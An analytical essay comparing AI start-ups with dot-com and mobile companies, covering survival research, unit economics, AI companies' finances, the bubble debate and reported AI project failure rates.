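When American companies began selling television sets in large numbers in the late 1940s, radio makers already had factories, engineers and dealers for a similar product. *Dominance by birthright* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) uses data on every American radio manufacturer and every company that entered television. The more experienced radio makers were more likely to enter, and those that did lasted longer and innovated more. Companies that had made radios came to dominate the television industry.

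Experience in radio did not guarantee survival in television. Crosley, one of the largest radio makers of the 1920s, stopped making television sets in 1956. The link between experience and survival may also be partly indirect, because a company that had done well in radio for 20 years was probably well run, and good management would have helped it in any new business.

Companies' experience mattered here, and their executives' own careers seem to have mattered less. *The path-to-profitability of Internet IPO firms* (Jain, Jayaraman and Kini, 2007) covers 160 internet companies that went public between January 1996 and February 2000. Of the companies that stayed unprofitable, 43% had a chief executive who came from a technology firm, compared with 36% of those that made a profit. A gap that small could be due to chance, and a previous employer is a crude measure of experience, but individual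 cases fit the result. Jeffrey Katzenberg, who founded the failed video service Quibi, had run Disney's film studio, and its chief executive, Meg Whitman, had run eBay.

In AI, the companies most like the radio makers are those that already sell X. But four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no established software business founded Cursor, the most successful start-up in AI coding tools.

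### Did the internet strengthen established companies?

The strategy scholar Michael Porter argued in "Strategy and the Internet", a March 2001 article in *Harvard Business Review*, that the internet would more often strengthen established companies than replace them. Any company could buy the technology, so having it gave no lasting advantage, and the internet made prices easier to compare. Companies would still have to compete through good products, efficient warehouses and well-known brands, which established companies already had.

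Online retail offers a partial test. Nikolaeva, in *Post-shakeout Performance, Survivor Bias and the Meaning of Success*, followed 460 online retailers, drawn from a 1998 shopping site, until September 2003. Some belonged to existing companies, such as store chains, and others were new ventures that sold only online. The estimates imply that the new ventures closed at roughly five times the rate of the others, after adjusting for what they sold, when they entered the market and how crowded it was.

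That fits Porter's argument, but Nikolaeva's sales data fit it less well. Among 93 of the retailers that were still operating and large enough to appear in a 2003 industry ranking, the ones with parent companies had no advantage in market share, and the new ventures may have been slightly ahead.

Survivorship bias could explain this. Suppose new ventures and websites with parent companies start out as equally good businesses. If only the best fifth of the new ventures survive, while parent companies' money keeps most of the other websites open, the average surviving new venture will be the better business. Parent companies therefore seem to have helped websites stay open more than they helped them sell.

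Porter's argument has held up fairly well in retail since then, with Amazon the major exception. The research firm eMarketer estimated that Amazon made about 38% of American online retail sales in 2023. Walmart came second with about 6%, and Target, Home Depot, Costco and Best Buy were also in the top ten.

The argument was much weaker where a website could do the whole job. Classified advertisements needed no warehouse, and people could read them on a free listings site such as Craigslist without a newspaper. American newspapers' classified revenue fell from nearly $20 billion in 2000 to less than $5 billion in 2012. Chegg was in the same position as the newspapers because its students needed only the answers. So the question for a founder is how much of X remains necessary once the new technology arrives.

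Early figures on AI favor the start-ups. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that start-ups received 63% of what businesses spent on AI applications that year, up from 36% in 2024. Menlo invests in Anthropic and in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in the result. The estimate may also miss AI that established companies add to existing subscriptions without charging separately. Those companies gain by keeping customers they might have lost, which is how Porter expected most established companies to benefit.

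### Technology that was hard to copy

Cockburn and Wagner (2007), in *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs*, followed 356 internet and software companies that went public on the NASDAQ between February 1998 and August 2001. By March 2005, 131 were still trading and 136 had merged or sold themselves. NASDAQ had delisted the other 89 because they were bankrupt or their shares had stayed below $1.

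Cockburn and Wagner found that companies with at least one patent application were 34% less likely to leave the exchange at any given time than companies with none, after allowing for differences in age, sales, profit, cash and venture backing. However, they counted mergers as exits, unlike the main dot-com study. Each additional patent application was associated with a 10% lower chance of a merger but had no clear link to business failure. Companies with many patents therefore seem to have been more likely to stay independent, which is not always the best result for shareholders.

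When Cockburn and Wagner counted only business-method patents, the benefit of having applied for more patents fell almost to zero. This is plausible because rivals could often avoid such a patent by changing a detail, as Barnes & Noble did when it added a step to its checkout. The other patents, which covered areas such as encryption, databases and moving data between computers, were harder to work around. But only 17 companies held patents that fell mainly in the business category, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

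Patents may also just be a sign of a good company. A firm needs engineers, money and something new before it can apply for one, and Cockburn and Wagner accept that this could explain their result. The number of times later inventors had cited a company's patents was a poor predictor of its survival, which supports this explanation. If patents protected companies, the important, often-cited ones should have protected them best.

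Two companies in the study did not fit the pattern. Red Hat sold support for Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy for free, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. Inktomi built search technology that few others could match and was worth about $25 billion at its peak in 2000. Yahoo agreed to buy it for about $235 million at the end of 2002.

Ease of copying may matter more as an industry ages. *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms* (Agarwal and Gort, 1996) used an annual directory of American manufacturers to track every producer of 25 new products from the first sale of each until 1991. About 5% of firms left each year while many companies were entering, compared with 11% during the later shakeout. In the first period, most major inventions came from outside the existing firms, and competitors could adopt them easily. Later inventions were mostly refinements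 that firms developed from their own experience, and these were harder to imitate. A company with an easily copied product can therefore do well for years before copying becomes a problem.

Economists disagree about what sets off a shakeout. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) attributes the tire shakeout of the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916. The mixer favored large factories, and firms that failed to adopt such technology closed. Changes in car sales did not explain the timing. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) examines tires and the three other industries that the dot-com researchers later used for comparison. It concludes that no single invention caused the shakeouts, and that some early entrants had gradually pulled ahead by innovating steadily.

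In both accounts, the survivors were better at using new technology, whether or not they owned it. Tire makers could buy a Banbury mixer, just as AI start-ups can buy access to the same models. Building a model does not guarantee success either, as Character.AI found.

### Profit on each sale

In the second quarter of 2000, only 14 of 339 internet companies stopped burning cash, according to a survey described in Olavsrud (2000), *Internet Companies Rapidly Consuming Cash*. One of the 14, the consulting firm Xpedior, still filed for bankruptcy the following year as its customers disappeared.

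Jain and colleagues measured how long internet companies took to make a profit after going public. Of their 160 companies, 59 (37%) had at least one quarter of operating profit, and half of those had it within three quarters of going public. Most investors who were told that profit would come later therefore didn't see it during the study. By the end of 2001, shares in 73 of the 160 companies had fallen below $1 at least once. Companies with the features associated with early profit were also more likely to avoid that fall.

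Each extra year of age when a company went public raised its chance of profit by about 9%. Companies that raised more money in their IPOs were less likely to become profitable, perhaps because they had more to waste. Around the IPO, the share owned by the three largest holders among officers and directors fell by an average of 14 percentage points in companies that stayed unprofitable and six points in those that made a profit. Insiders may have known which companies were weak, but an insider's percentage also falls when a company issues many new shares, even if the insider sells nothing.

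When a company went public mattered too. Among the companies Cockburn and Wagner studied, those that did so when the NASDAQ was 1,000 points higher were almost 30% less likely to survive. Some of the apparent difference in quality between survivors and failures therefore reflects whether they sold shares in 1998 or in early 2000.

Amazon survived without an early overall profit, reporting its first profitable quarter four and a half years after its IPO, but it was making a profit on what it sold. In 2000 it had about 24 cents left from each dollar of sales after the cost of the goods, so higher sales could eventually pay for its warehouses and programmers. Pets.com was selling goods for less than it paid for them. Jain and colleagues' measure would count both companies as unprofitable, so their study can't show how much profit on each sale matters.

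For software, the equivalent measure is gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Established software companies often have gross margins of 70% to 80%. Bessemer Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies, reported in 2025 that the fastest-growing AI start-ups it had studied had margins of only about 25%, while a slower-growing group had about 60%. Selling a product for little more than it costs to provide may explain both the fast growth and the thin margins. Bessemer had picked out these companies as successes, so the figures don't show how many others failed with similar margins.

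### Customers who stay

A low margin matters less if customers stay long. If a company keeps the same fraction *r* of its customers every month, the average customer pays for 1/(1 − *r*) months. That is ten months if the company keeps 90% of its customers each month, and twenty if it keeps 95%. The table shows what a customer who pays $20 a month is worth at the two margins Bessemer reported.

| Gross margin | 90% of customers stay each month | 95% of customers stay each month |
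|---|---|---|
| 25% ($5 a month) | $50 | $100 |
| 60% ($12 a month) | $120 | $240 |

A company that spends $60 on advertising to win each customer loses money only in the first case. Real customers don't leave at a steady rate, since many try a product once and never return, but the calculation shows why each figure is of little use without the other.

AI products seem to lose customers faster than other software. RevenueCat, which sells subscription tools to app developers, reported in 2026 that about 21% of people who bought an annual subscription to an AI app still had it after a year, compared with about 31% for other apps. AI apps also converted more of their free trials into paid subscriptions. This suggests that many people pay once out of curiosity, then find that they don't need the product or that something better has appeared.

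Price seems to make an even bigger difference. ChartMogul, which sells software for tracking subscriptions, reported in 2025 that the typical AI company kept about 40% of its revenue from existing customers after a year, not counting increases in what those customers paid. Companies charging less than $50 a month kept about 23%, and those charging more than $250 kept about 70%. At a steady rate of loss, customers would stay on average about nine months with the lower-priced companies and nearly three years with the higher-priced ones.

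Both vendors have data only on companies that use their software, and they sell tools meant to reduce such losses. The price gap also doesn't mean that a founder can keep customers by charging more. Expensive products usually go to businesses, which sign contracts, train staff and connect the product to their other systems. A consumer AI product that costs $300 a month would probably just have fewer customers.

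Loyal customers can't protect a company that stops attracting new ones. In 2015 AOL still had about two million subscribers to its dial-up internet service, years after most households had switched to broadband. Those subscribers paid every month and cost little to serve, but AOL ended the service in 2025.

### Network effects

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. A telephone network with 100 users can connect 4,950 pairs of people, while one with 1,000 users can connect 499,500, about a hundred times as many. People rarely want to call everyone, so the network's value doesn't grow that fast, but a new user still has good reason to join the larger network.

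In *Information Rules* (1998), the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian explained that growth attracts more growth and can "tip" a market to one product. The book was popular with internet founders, but they often forgot the conditions it gave for tipping. A market is likely to tip if large producers have much lower costs and customers want much the same thing, and unlikely to tip if customers want variety.

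The economist Stan Liebowitz argued in *Re-Thinking the Network Economy* (2002) that investors had applied the theory of network effects to markets where it didn't hold. An auction site such as eBay has a strong network effect, because sellers go where the buyers are and buyers go where the sellers are. Pets.com had no such effect. Its costs per order might have fallen as it grew, but that is an ordinary economy of scale, which an established retailer can have too.

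Liebowitz also denied that the first company in a market with network effects would keep its lead. He and Stephen Margolis had compared software companies' market shares with reviews in computer magazines and found that better products usually overtook popular ones. For example, Microsoft's Excel replaced Lotus 1-2-3 as the leading spreadsheet after reviewers came to prefer Excel.

Nikolaeva's figures are consistent with Liebowitz's distinction. After the shakeout, the four largest online sellers of books, music and videos had 84% of sales in their category, even though buyers of books don't need other buyers. The top four had 48% in clothing, where tastes vary more, and 41% in sporting goods. So online retail could become concentrated without a network effect, but it often didn't.

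Entering early helped these retailers only briefly. During a retailer's first two years, each year it had entered behind the first company in its category was associated with an 18% higher closure rate, a barely significant difference. But among retailers more than five years old, the earliest entrants were much more likely to close. Order of entry had no clear effect on survivors' market share.

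The reversal may partly reflect when the companies opened. A retailer that opened in 1995 turned five in 2000, as the money was running out, while one that opened in 1998 turned five in 2003, after the worst had passed. Nikolaeva allowed for changes in the NASDAQ, but share prices may not capture everything that made 2000 and 2001 difficult. Even so, the results don't support the belief that an early start would keep later companies out.

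Even real network effects can fail to protect a market leader. eBay led China's online auction market in 2003, when Alibaba launched Taobao, which charged sellers nothing. Taobao overtook eBay within a few years, and eBay gave up its own Chinese site at the end of 2006.

Most AI products have weak network effects. A writing assistant, for example, works equally well with a thousand users or a million. Some companies can learn from their users, however. In September 2025 Cursor said that it had retrained the model behind its code suggestions on programmers' responses to them, and that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions but had a 28% higher acceptance rate. But each additional response probably teaches the model less than the one before, so a rival with far fewer users might do nearly as well.

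### A supplier that can become a rival

A wrapper's costs depend largely on what the model provider charges, and the provider may also sell a competing product. In a hypothetical example, a wrapper charges each customer $20 a month, pays the provider $12 for that customer's use of the model, spends $5 on everything else, and makes $3. Running the model costs the provider only $6, so with the same $5 in other costs, it could sell its own version for $15 and make $4. The wrapper would lose $2 at that price.

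Cheaper models help less than founders might expect. If the provider halves its price to $6, the wrapper's profit rises to $9 a month at first. But competing wrappers get the same saving, and one will probably cut its price to win customers. Over time, most of the benefit goes to customers unless the wrapper has something others can't copy. The saving can also disappear if customers use the model more, as they do when they give agents long tasks.

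New model features hurt Jasper, while better coding models helped Cursor. A wrapper gains from a better model if the wrapper's own work is still needed, and loses if its main job was to make up for the model's weaknesses.

A company can depend on a rival and still do well. Netflix rents most of its computing from Amazon, whose Prime Video competes with it, but Amazon has little control over Netflix's customers, and several other companies rent out similar computers. Zynga was in a much weaker position in 2011, when about 93% of its revenue came through Facebook. Facebook controlled how players found Zynga's games, and Zynga had no comparable platform to move them to.

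An AI start-up that can switch between several good models is closer to Netflix's position, even if it owns no model. But switching works only if customers accept the alternatives. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf could still offer models from OpenAI and Google, but many programmers preferred Claude, and some could keep using it in Windsurf only by paying Anthropic separately. Anthropic restored the access in July, after Cognition bought Windsurf.

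## How does the AI wave differ from the earlier ones?

AI companies have found paying customers much faster than the dot-coms did, but they are spending far more to serve them. Anthropic, which started in 2021, had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). That is nearly 12 times Amazon's sales for all of 2000, five years after it opened, or about six times after inflation.

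| | Internet | Mobile | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a leading new company | Amazon, $2.8 billion in 2000 | Uber, about $14 billion in 2019 | Anthropic, $33.24 billion in nine months of 2026 |
| Users | About 400 million people online at the end of 2000 | About 1 billion smartphones in use in late 2012 | About 800 million people using ChatGPT each week in October 2025 |
| Infrastructure investment as a share of US GDP | 0.8% a year for telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | Roughly 0.2% for mobile networks, 2013 | About 2.5% for data centers and their equipment, 2026 |
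| Who mainly paid | Buyers of shares and telecom bonds | Phone companies and venture capitalists | Large technology companies, from profits and increasingly from debt |
| Cost of one more customer | Almost nothing for a web page, a lot for a delivered bag of dog food | Almost nothing for an app, a worker's time for a cleaning | Computing power for every request |

ChatGPT spread quickly partly because the internet and mobile waves had already given people the devices and connections they needed to use it. Someone who wanted to go online in 1998 had to buy a computer and a connection, but anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT within a minute. Businesses are adopting AI more slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that adoption was growing fast but that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all.

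### What the leading companies earn and lose

The chipmaker Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to late October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That profit is more than twice the combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

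Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but its growth had slowed, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue rose about 147% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this to the $5 billion it spent on short-term rentals of extra computing power.

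Xinhua also reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion over the nine months, but this figure is a poor guide to how the business is doing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attributes nearly all of the first-half loss to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. As the company's value rose, accounting rules made it record a larger debt to the noteholders. This change took no cash out of the company, which collected $3.45 billion more than it spent in those six months.

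OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts growth in the third quarter at nearly 50%. But OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026) gives a higher figure of $13.5 billion, presumably because the lower one leaves out some expenses. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026.

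### The cost of serving a customer

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter and took in $11.6 billion, or 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. Two quarters earlier, it spent more than $1.40 for each dollar of revenue. Some of this money presumably goes to training new models, so serving customers probably costs less than 48 cents. An established software company typically spends 20 to 30 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers.

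More orders would have lowered Webvan's cost per order, but an AI company's computing bill rises with use, and its best customers are often the most expensive to serve.

### Who is paying for the data centers

Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or roughly 2.5% of US GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. An earlier draft put the telecom and fiber build-out of 1996 to 2003 at 0.8% a year and American railroads from 1865 to 1890 at 2.4%. Van Nieuwerburgh raised his AI projection from 2.8% to 3.6% between March and September, so it is far from settled.

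Fiber was only part of the dot-com boom. Businesses of every kind were also buying computers and software in the 1990s. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements, 2026) counts all of that spending and finds that technology investment rose about twice as much, relative to GDP, as AI investment had by 2025. It also notes that most of the spending in the 1990s came from companies that used the technology, while most of it now comes from companies that sell it. A bank that bought computers in 1998 could benefit by running its own business better, but a company that builds a data center for others to use needs customers who will pay for it.

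Furman estimates that the build-out has raised American GDP by only about 0.3% so far. Spending on data centers was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't count toward American GDP. The effect is about 0.6% if it includes the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend. If the boom ended and those share gains disappeared, his model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. In *What If?*, Furman cautions that this model, which the Federal Reserve uses, tends to show small responses. Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth fell by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms, and fell most after the dot-com boom.

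Until recently, companies paid for most of the construction out of profits. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together invested $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their investment to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their businesses generate. So they are borrowing, and some of the debt is hard to see.

Meta's Hyperion data center, which will cost about $30 billion, shows how this works. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the site from 2029 in four-year leases. It may leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed amount, Meta has to make up the difference. Neither the future rent nor this guarantee appears as a debt in Meta's accounts, although Meta will certainly have to honor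 one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the interest will be over $5 billion more than if Meta had borrowed directly.

Model providers depend much more on selling shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and $81.34 billion in its November IPO. The IPO alone brought in about 11 times as much as all the "Uber for X" companies on Madrigal's list had raised combined.

### Models that improve within months

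The speed of improvement is probably the difference that matters most to a start-up. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, or more than twentyfold each year, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). Better algorithms contributed more than extra data centers or faster chips did. The quality adjustment depends heavily on how one values a better answer, so the direction of the growth is more reliable than the exact figure.

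A product built around a model's weakness can lose its purpose quickly. In March 2023 the model behind the free version of ChatGPT could handle only about 3,000 words at a time, too few for a long report. ChatPDF, launched that month, split a document into passages and sent the model only those most relevant to a user's question. In late October, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT's paying subscribers upload PDFs directly, and in November it announced a model that could read about 300 pages at once. ChatPDF stayed online, but ChatGPT's subscribers no longer needed it for most documents.

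Progress can also revive an idea. Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 model a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps itself. Programmers were excited about it, but it often went in circles or lost track of the task, because small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 12% of the time (0.9 to the 20th power). At 99%, it will succeed 82% of the time. By February 2026, Claude Code, which works in much the same way, was one of the best-selling coding tools. Better models were part of the reason, but Claude Code also does a narrower job than Auto-GPT attempted and can run a program to see whether it works.

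The earlier waves also revived failed ideas, but founders had to wait much longer. Chewy opened 11 years after Pets.com closed, when far more people shopped online, whereas Auto-GPT's idea became a large business within three years. An old failure is therefore weaker evidence against an idea than it used to be, if the product failed because the model wasn't good enough. This doesn't apply to products that failed because few people wanted them, as Humane's pin probably did.

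Fast improvement also gives customers a reason to hesitate. A company that expects a better, cheaper tool in six months won't want to sign a three-year contract now, which makes it harder for a start-up to build the loyal customer base it needs.

### The four conditions for a bubble, applied to AI

Goldfarb told *Wired* in October 2025 that AI scored eight out of eight on the scale he and Kirsch used for their four conditions. Events in 2026 mostly support that score.

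Nvidia clearly makes money from AI, with a gross margin of about 75%, but investors still don't know who else will. Model providers' profits are much less certain. In October 2026 OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Compared with 2023, there is less doubt about whether people will pay for AI, but nearly as much about whether selling it will be profitable.

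The supply of pure plays has grown a lot. In 2025, investors could mostly bet on a model provider only through companies with other large businesses, such as Microsoft or Google. Anthropic's shares now trade on the NASDAQ. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, but it isn't a pure play because it also launches rockets.

The AI wave has a story, and ChatGPT's release started it, roughly as Lindbergh's flight did for aviation. The story that AI will eventually do most work is unusually hard to disprove, because companies can always count today's losses as investments in that future. Get Big Fast, a strategy from the internet wave, let companies justify losses in the same way.

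It is hardest to judge whether inexperienced investors are involved. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for individual investors. Those shares were worth as much as $16 billion at the offer price. But individuals are not always novices, and most of the money for data centers has come from a few experienced companies. The jump in Allbirds' shares is better evidence of naive buying.

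So all four conditions are present, and there are more pure plays than when Goldfarb gave his score. None of the conditions can be used to predict when a bubble will burst.

### The case that it is a bubble

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that a sharp fall in share prices was becoming more likely. That month the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom with the late 1990s. He thought a crash was unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies had funded little of the investment with debt. Borrowing has grown since then, which weakens his argument.

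Aldasoro and colleagues describe the risks to the economy as moderate, but note that lenders and shareholders seem to disagree about AI firms. Investment funds that lend directly to companies charged AI firms interest 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 points for other firms, which suggests that they consider AI loans about as safe as any others. Share prices, however, imply extraordinary growth, and businesses with such prospects are usually risky, so either the lenders are charging too little or the shareholders are paying too much.

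In *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, Ahamed (2026), a historian of finance, compares AI spending to the American railroad boom that ended in the panic of 1873. He says that boom was the last time private investors put 2% to 3% of GDP into a new kind of infrastructure.

Critics also object that suppliers are investing in their own customers. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill data centers with Nvidia's chips, but it put in $30 billion the following February instead. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends it all on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit. Overall, it has spent $2.5 billion in cash and received shares in the customer. This is a good deal if the customer does well, but if the customer fails, the chipmaker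 has given the chips away. Around 2000, the equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in credit, and many of them could not repay what they borrowed.

These deals are too small to explain Nvidia's sales. Even the full $30 billion is only about 25% of what Nvidia sold in its latest quarter. But money can also circulate less visibly. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from start-ups that pay for its models with venture capital, and that revenue could disappear if they fail. Yahoo sold a lot of advertising to dot-coms, and its revenue fell from $1.1 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001.

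### The case for real demand

The optimists' best evidence is the customers, since Pets.com never had anything comparable. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year by the time it filed to go public, compared with 950 in September 2025. Few of these can be start-ups living on venture capital, because there aren't enough well-funded ones.

AI companies are also short of computing power. OpenAI closed Sora partly to free up chips, and Anthropic gave up a quarterly profit to rent more. The fiber companies, by contrast, had far more capacity than they could sell. In 2002, telecom companies were using less than 3% of American fiber-optic lines.

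Computing capacity is scarce now, but a glut could still follow. Telecom companies built too much fiber because many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would have meant about 2,000-fold growth in three years. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it was doubling roughly once a year, or about 8-fold in three years. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light through one fiber, so each line carried much more. Better algorithms could likewise let each data center handle more work by reducing the computing that each answer needs. So far, though, customers' longer tasks have used up the savings.

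The dispute therefore depends on future revenue. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. The commitments will look prudent if revenue grows tenfold, but even if growth stops, Tully calculates that Anthropic must pay $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

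National productivity statistics are still inconclusive. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them debatable and not large. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the recent figures look nothing like those of the internet boom. The J-curve would predict weak figures at this stage even if AI succeeds, so weak figures are poor evidence for either side.

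### How a useful technology can ruin its investors

A technology can be useful to everyone and still lose money for its investors, because their return depends on the price they paid and on how much of the benefit the company can keep. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a fiber network and expects to earn $1 billion a year from it. Four rivals build networks too, competition drives prices down, and each network earns only $200 million a year. A buyer who wants the 10% return that the original investors expected will now pay only $2 billion for the network, so those investors have lost 80% of their money. The network still works as well as before, and its customers pay much less.

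Global Crossing, which laid fiber under the oceans, followed this pattern. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion, and two Asian companies agreed to buy 61.5% of it for $250 million. YouTube launched three years later and could send video to millions of people over connections that had become cheap. The railroads behind the panic of 1873 have a similar history. Jay Cooke's bank failed that September after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. The railway went bankrupt in 1875 and reached the Pacific coast in 1883.

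Shareholders can lose money even when a company succeeds. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. It went on to earn billions, but its shares did not return to their peak until December 2025.

An AI crash would probably leave less behind than the fiber crash did. Railroad track and buried fiber last for decades, but about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center is computing equipment, which may be out of date within a few years. The buildings and power lines would stay useful longer. A start-up that survived the crash might rent computing power very cheaply, but it would have less time to benefit from the low prices than YouTube had.

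## How many AI product ideas should one expect to fail?

Perhaps three in four of the AI product ideas that founders pitch today will either never launch or disappear within five years of launching. This rough estimate is based mostly on what happened to the dot-coms. The failure rates usually quoted for AI are a poor starting point because they cover companies' internal projects rather than products that start-ups sell.

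The best-known figures are 42% from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), 95% from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project, and a forecast of "over 40%" from Gartner (2025).

| Figure | Where the data came from | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (S&P Global) | An online survey of 1,006 managers and staff in North America and Europe, October–November 2024 | Companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into regular use |
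| 95% (Challapally and colleagues) | Interviews at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and about 300 public AI projects, January–June 2025 | Organizations without a specialized AI tool that had brought a marked and lasting benefit |
| Over 40% (Gartner) | The judgment of Gartner's analysts, June 2025 | AI agent projects that companies will cancel by the end of 2027 |

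### Companies or projects?

Respondents to an S&P Global survey said that, on average, 46% of their company's AI proofs of concept, or small trials of an idea, never reached regular use. In the same survey, 42% of companies had dropped more than half of their trials.

The two figures are close, but one is the average share of trials that companies drop and the other is the share of companies that drop most of their trials. Suppose four companies out of ten drop all their trials and the other six drop a tenth of theirs. The average is 46%, and 40% of the companies have dropped most of their trials. If the four drop 60% and the six drop 37%, the average is still about 46% and the share of companies is still 40%. So we can't tell from S&P Global's figures whether some companies fail at nearly everything or most companies fail about half the time.

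The 42% was up from 17% a year earlier. Counting only companies that dropped more than half their trials can exaggerate a change like this, because a company that goes from dropping 45% to dropping 55% is newly counted. *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) also made the figure look newer than it was by giving it as the figure for 2025 "so far", although S&P Global had finished the survey in November 2024.

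Dropping a trial isn't always a failure. Some companies start several AI pilots at once and assume that some won't work, according to Channel Dive. In the same S&P Global survey, 60% of companies investing in AI had put generative AI into use, compared with the 47% that had expected to a year earlier. Companies were probably dropping more ideas because they were trying more.

In newer data from S&P Global (2026), companies had ended a smaller share of their AI projects, 26% on average. But the survey asked about projects begun in the previous 12 months, and many of those were still under way and could fail later. Energy and utility companies, for which the report gives more detail, had ended 34% of their projects, while 37% were running and delivering value. Excluding the 29% with no clear result, they had ended 48%, which is close to the older average. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and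 Johnston, 2026) describes many projects as stuck in limited use, although companies thought most were delivering value.

### How the MIT report reached 95%

Challapally and colleagues wrote that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The closest thing to a source for that figure is a chart about specialized AI tools, as opposed to general chatbots. It shows that 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one and 5% had succeeded with one.

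If all three percentages refer to the same organizations, then out of every 100, 40 never considered a specialized tool, 40 considered one without trying it, 15 tried one without success, and five succeeded. So most of the 95% had never tried a specialized tool, and the failure rate among the 20 organizations that had was 75%. For general chatbots, 50% of organizations had run a trial and 40% had gone on to use one, so the failure rate was 20%.

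Even the 75% figure is uncertain. If the chart describes the 52 organizations interviewed, about ten had tried a specialized tool and two or three had succeeded. Three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The report also gives two definitions of success. One requires users or executives to say that the tool had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The other requires the company to be using the tool after the trial and measuring its results. BigDATAwire notes that trials with some benefit but no sustained gain in profit counted as failures. It also notes that tools from outside partners reached regular use 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. Both rates are higher than the 25% in the chart, so they must come from a different count.

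Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objected that the report never explains its 95% figure, and quoted Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who said NANDA should release its data or retract the report. Raynovich also suspected a commercial motive, because NANDA develops ways for AI agents to work together. The report concludes that companies need AI systems that learn and remember, and names NANDA's own technology as part of the answer. As counterevidence, Raynovich cited a collection of more than 130 successful corporate AI projects, but he admitted that he had gone looking for successes.

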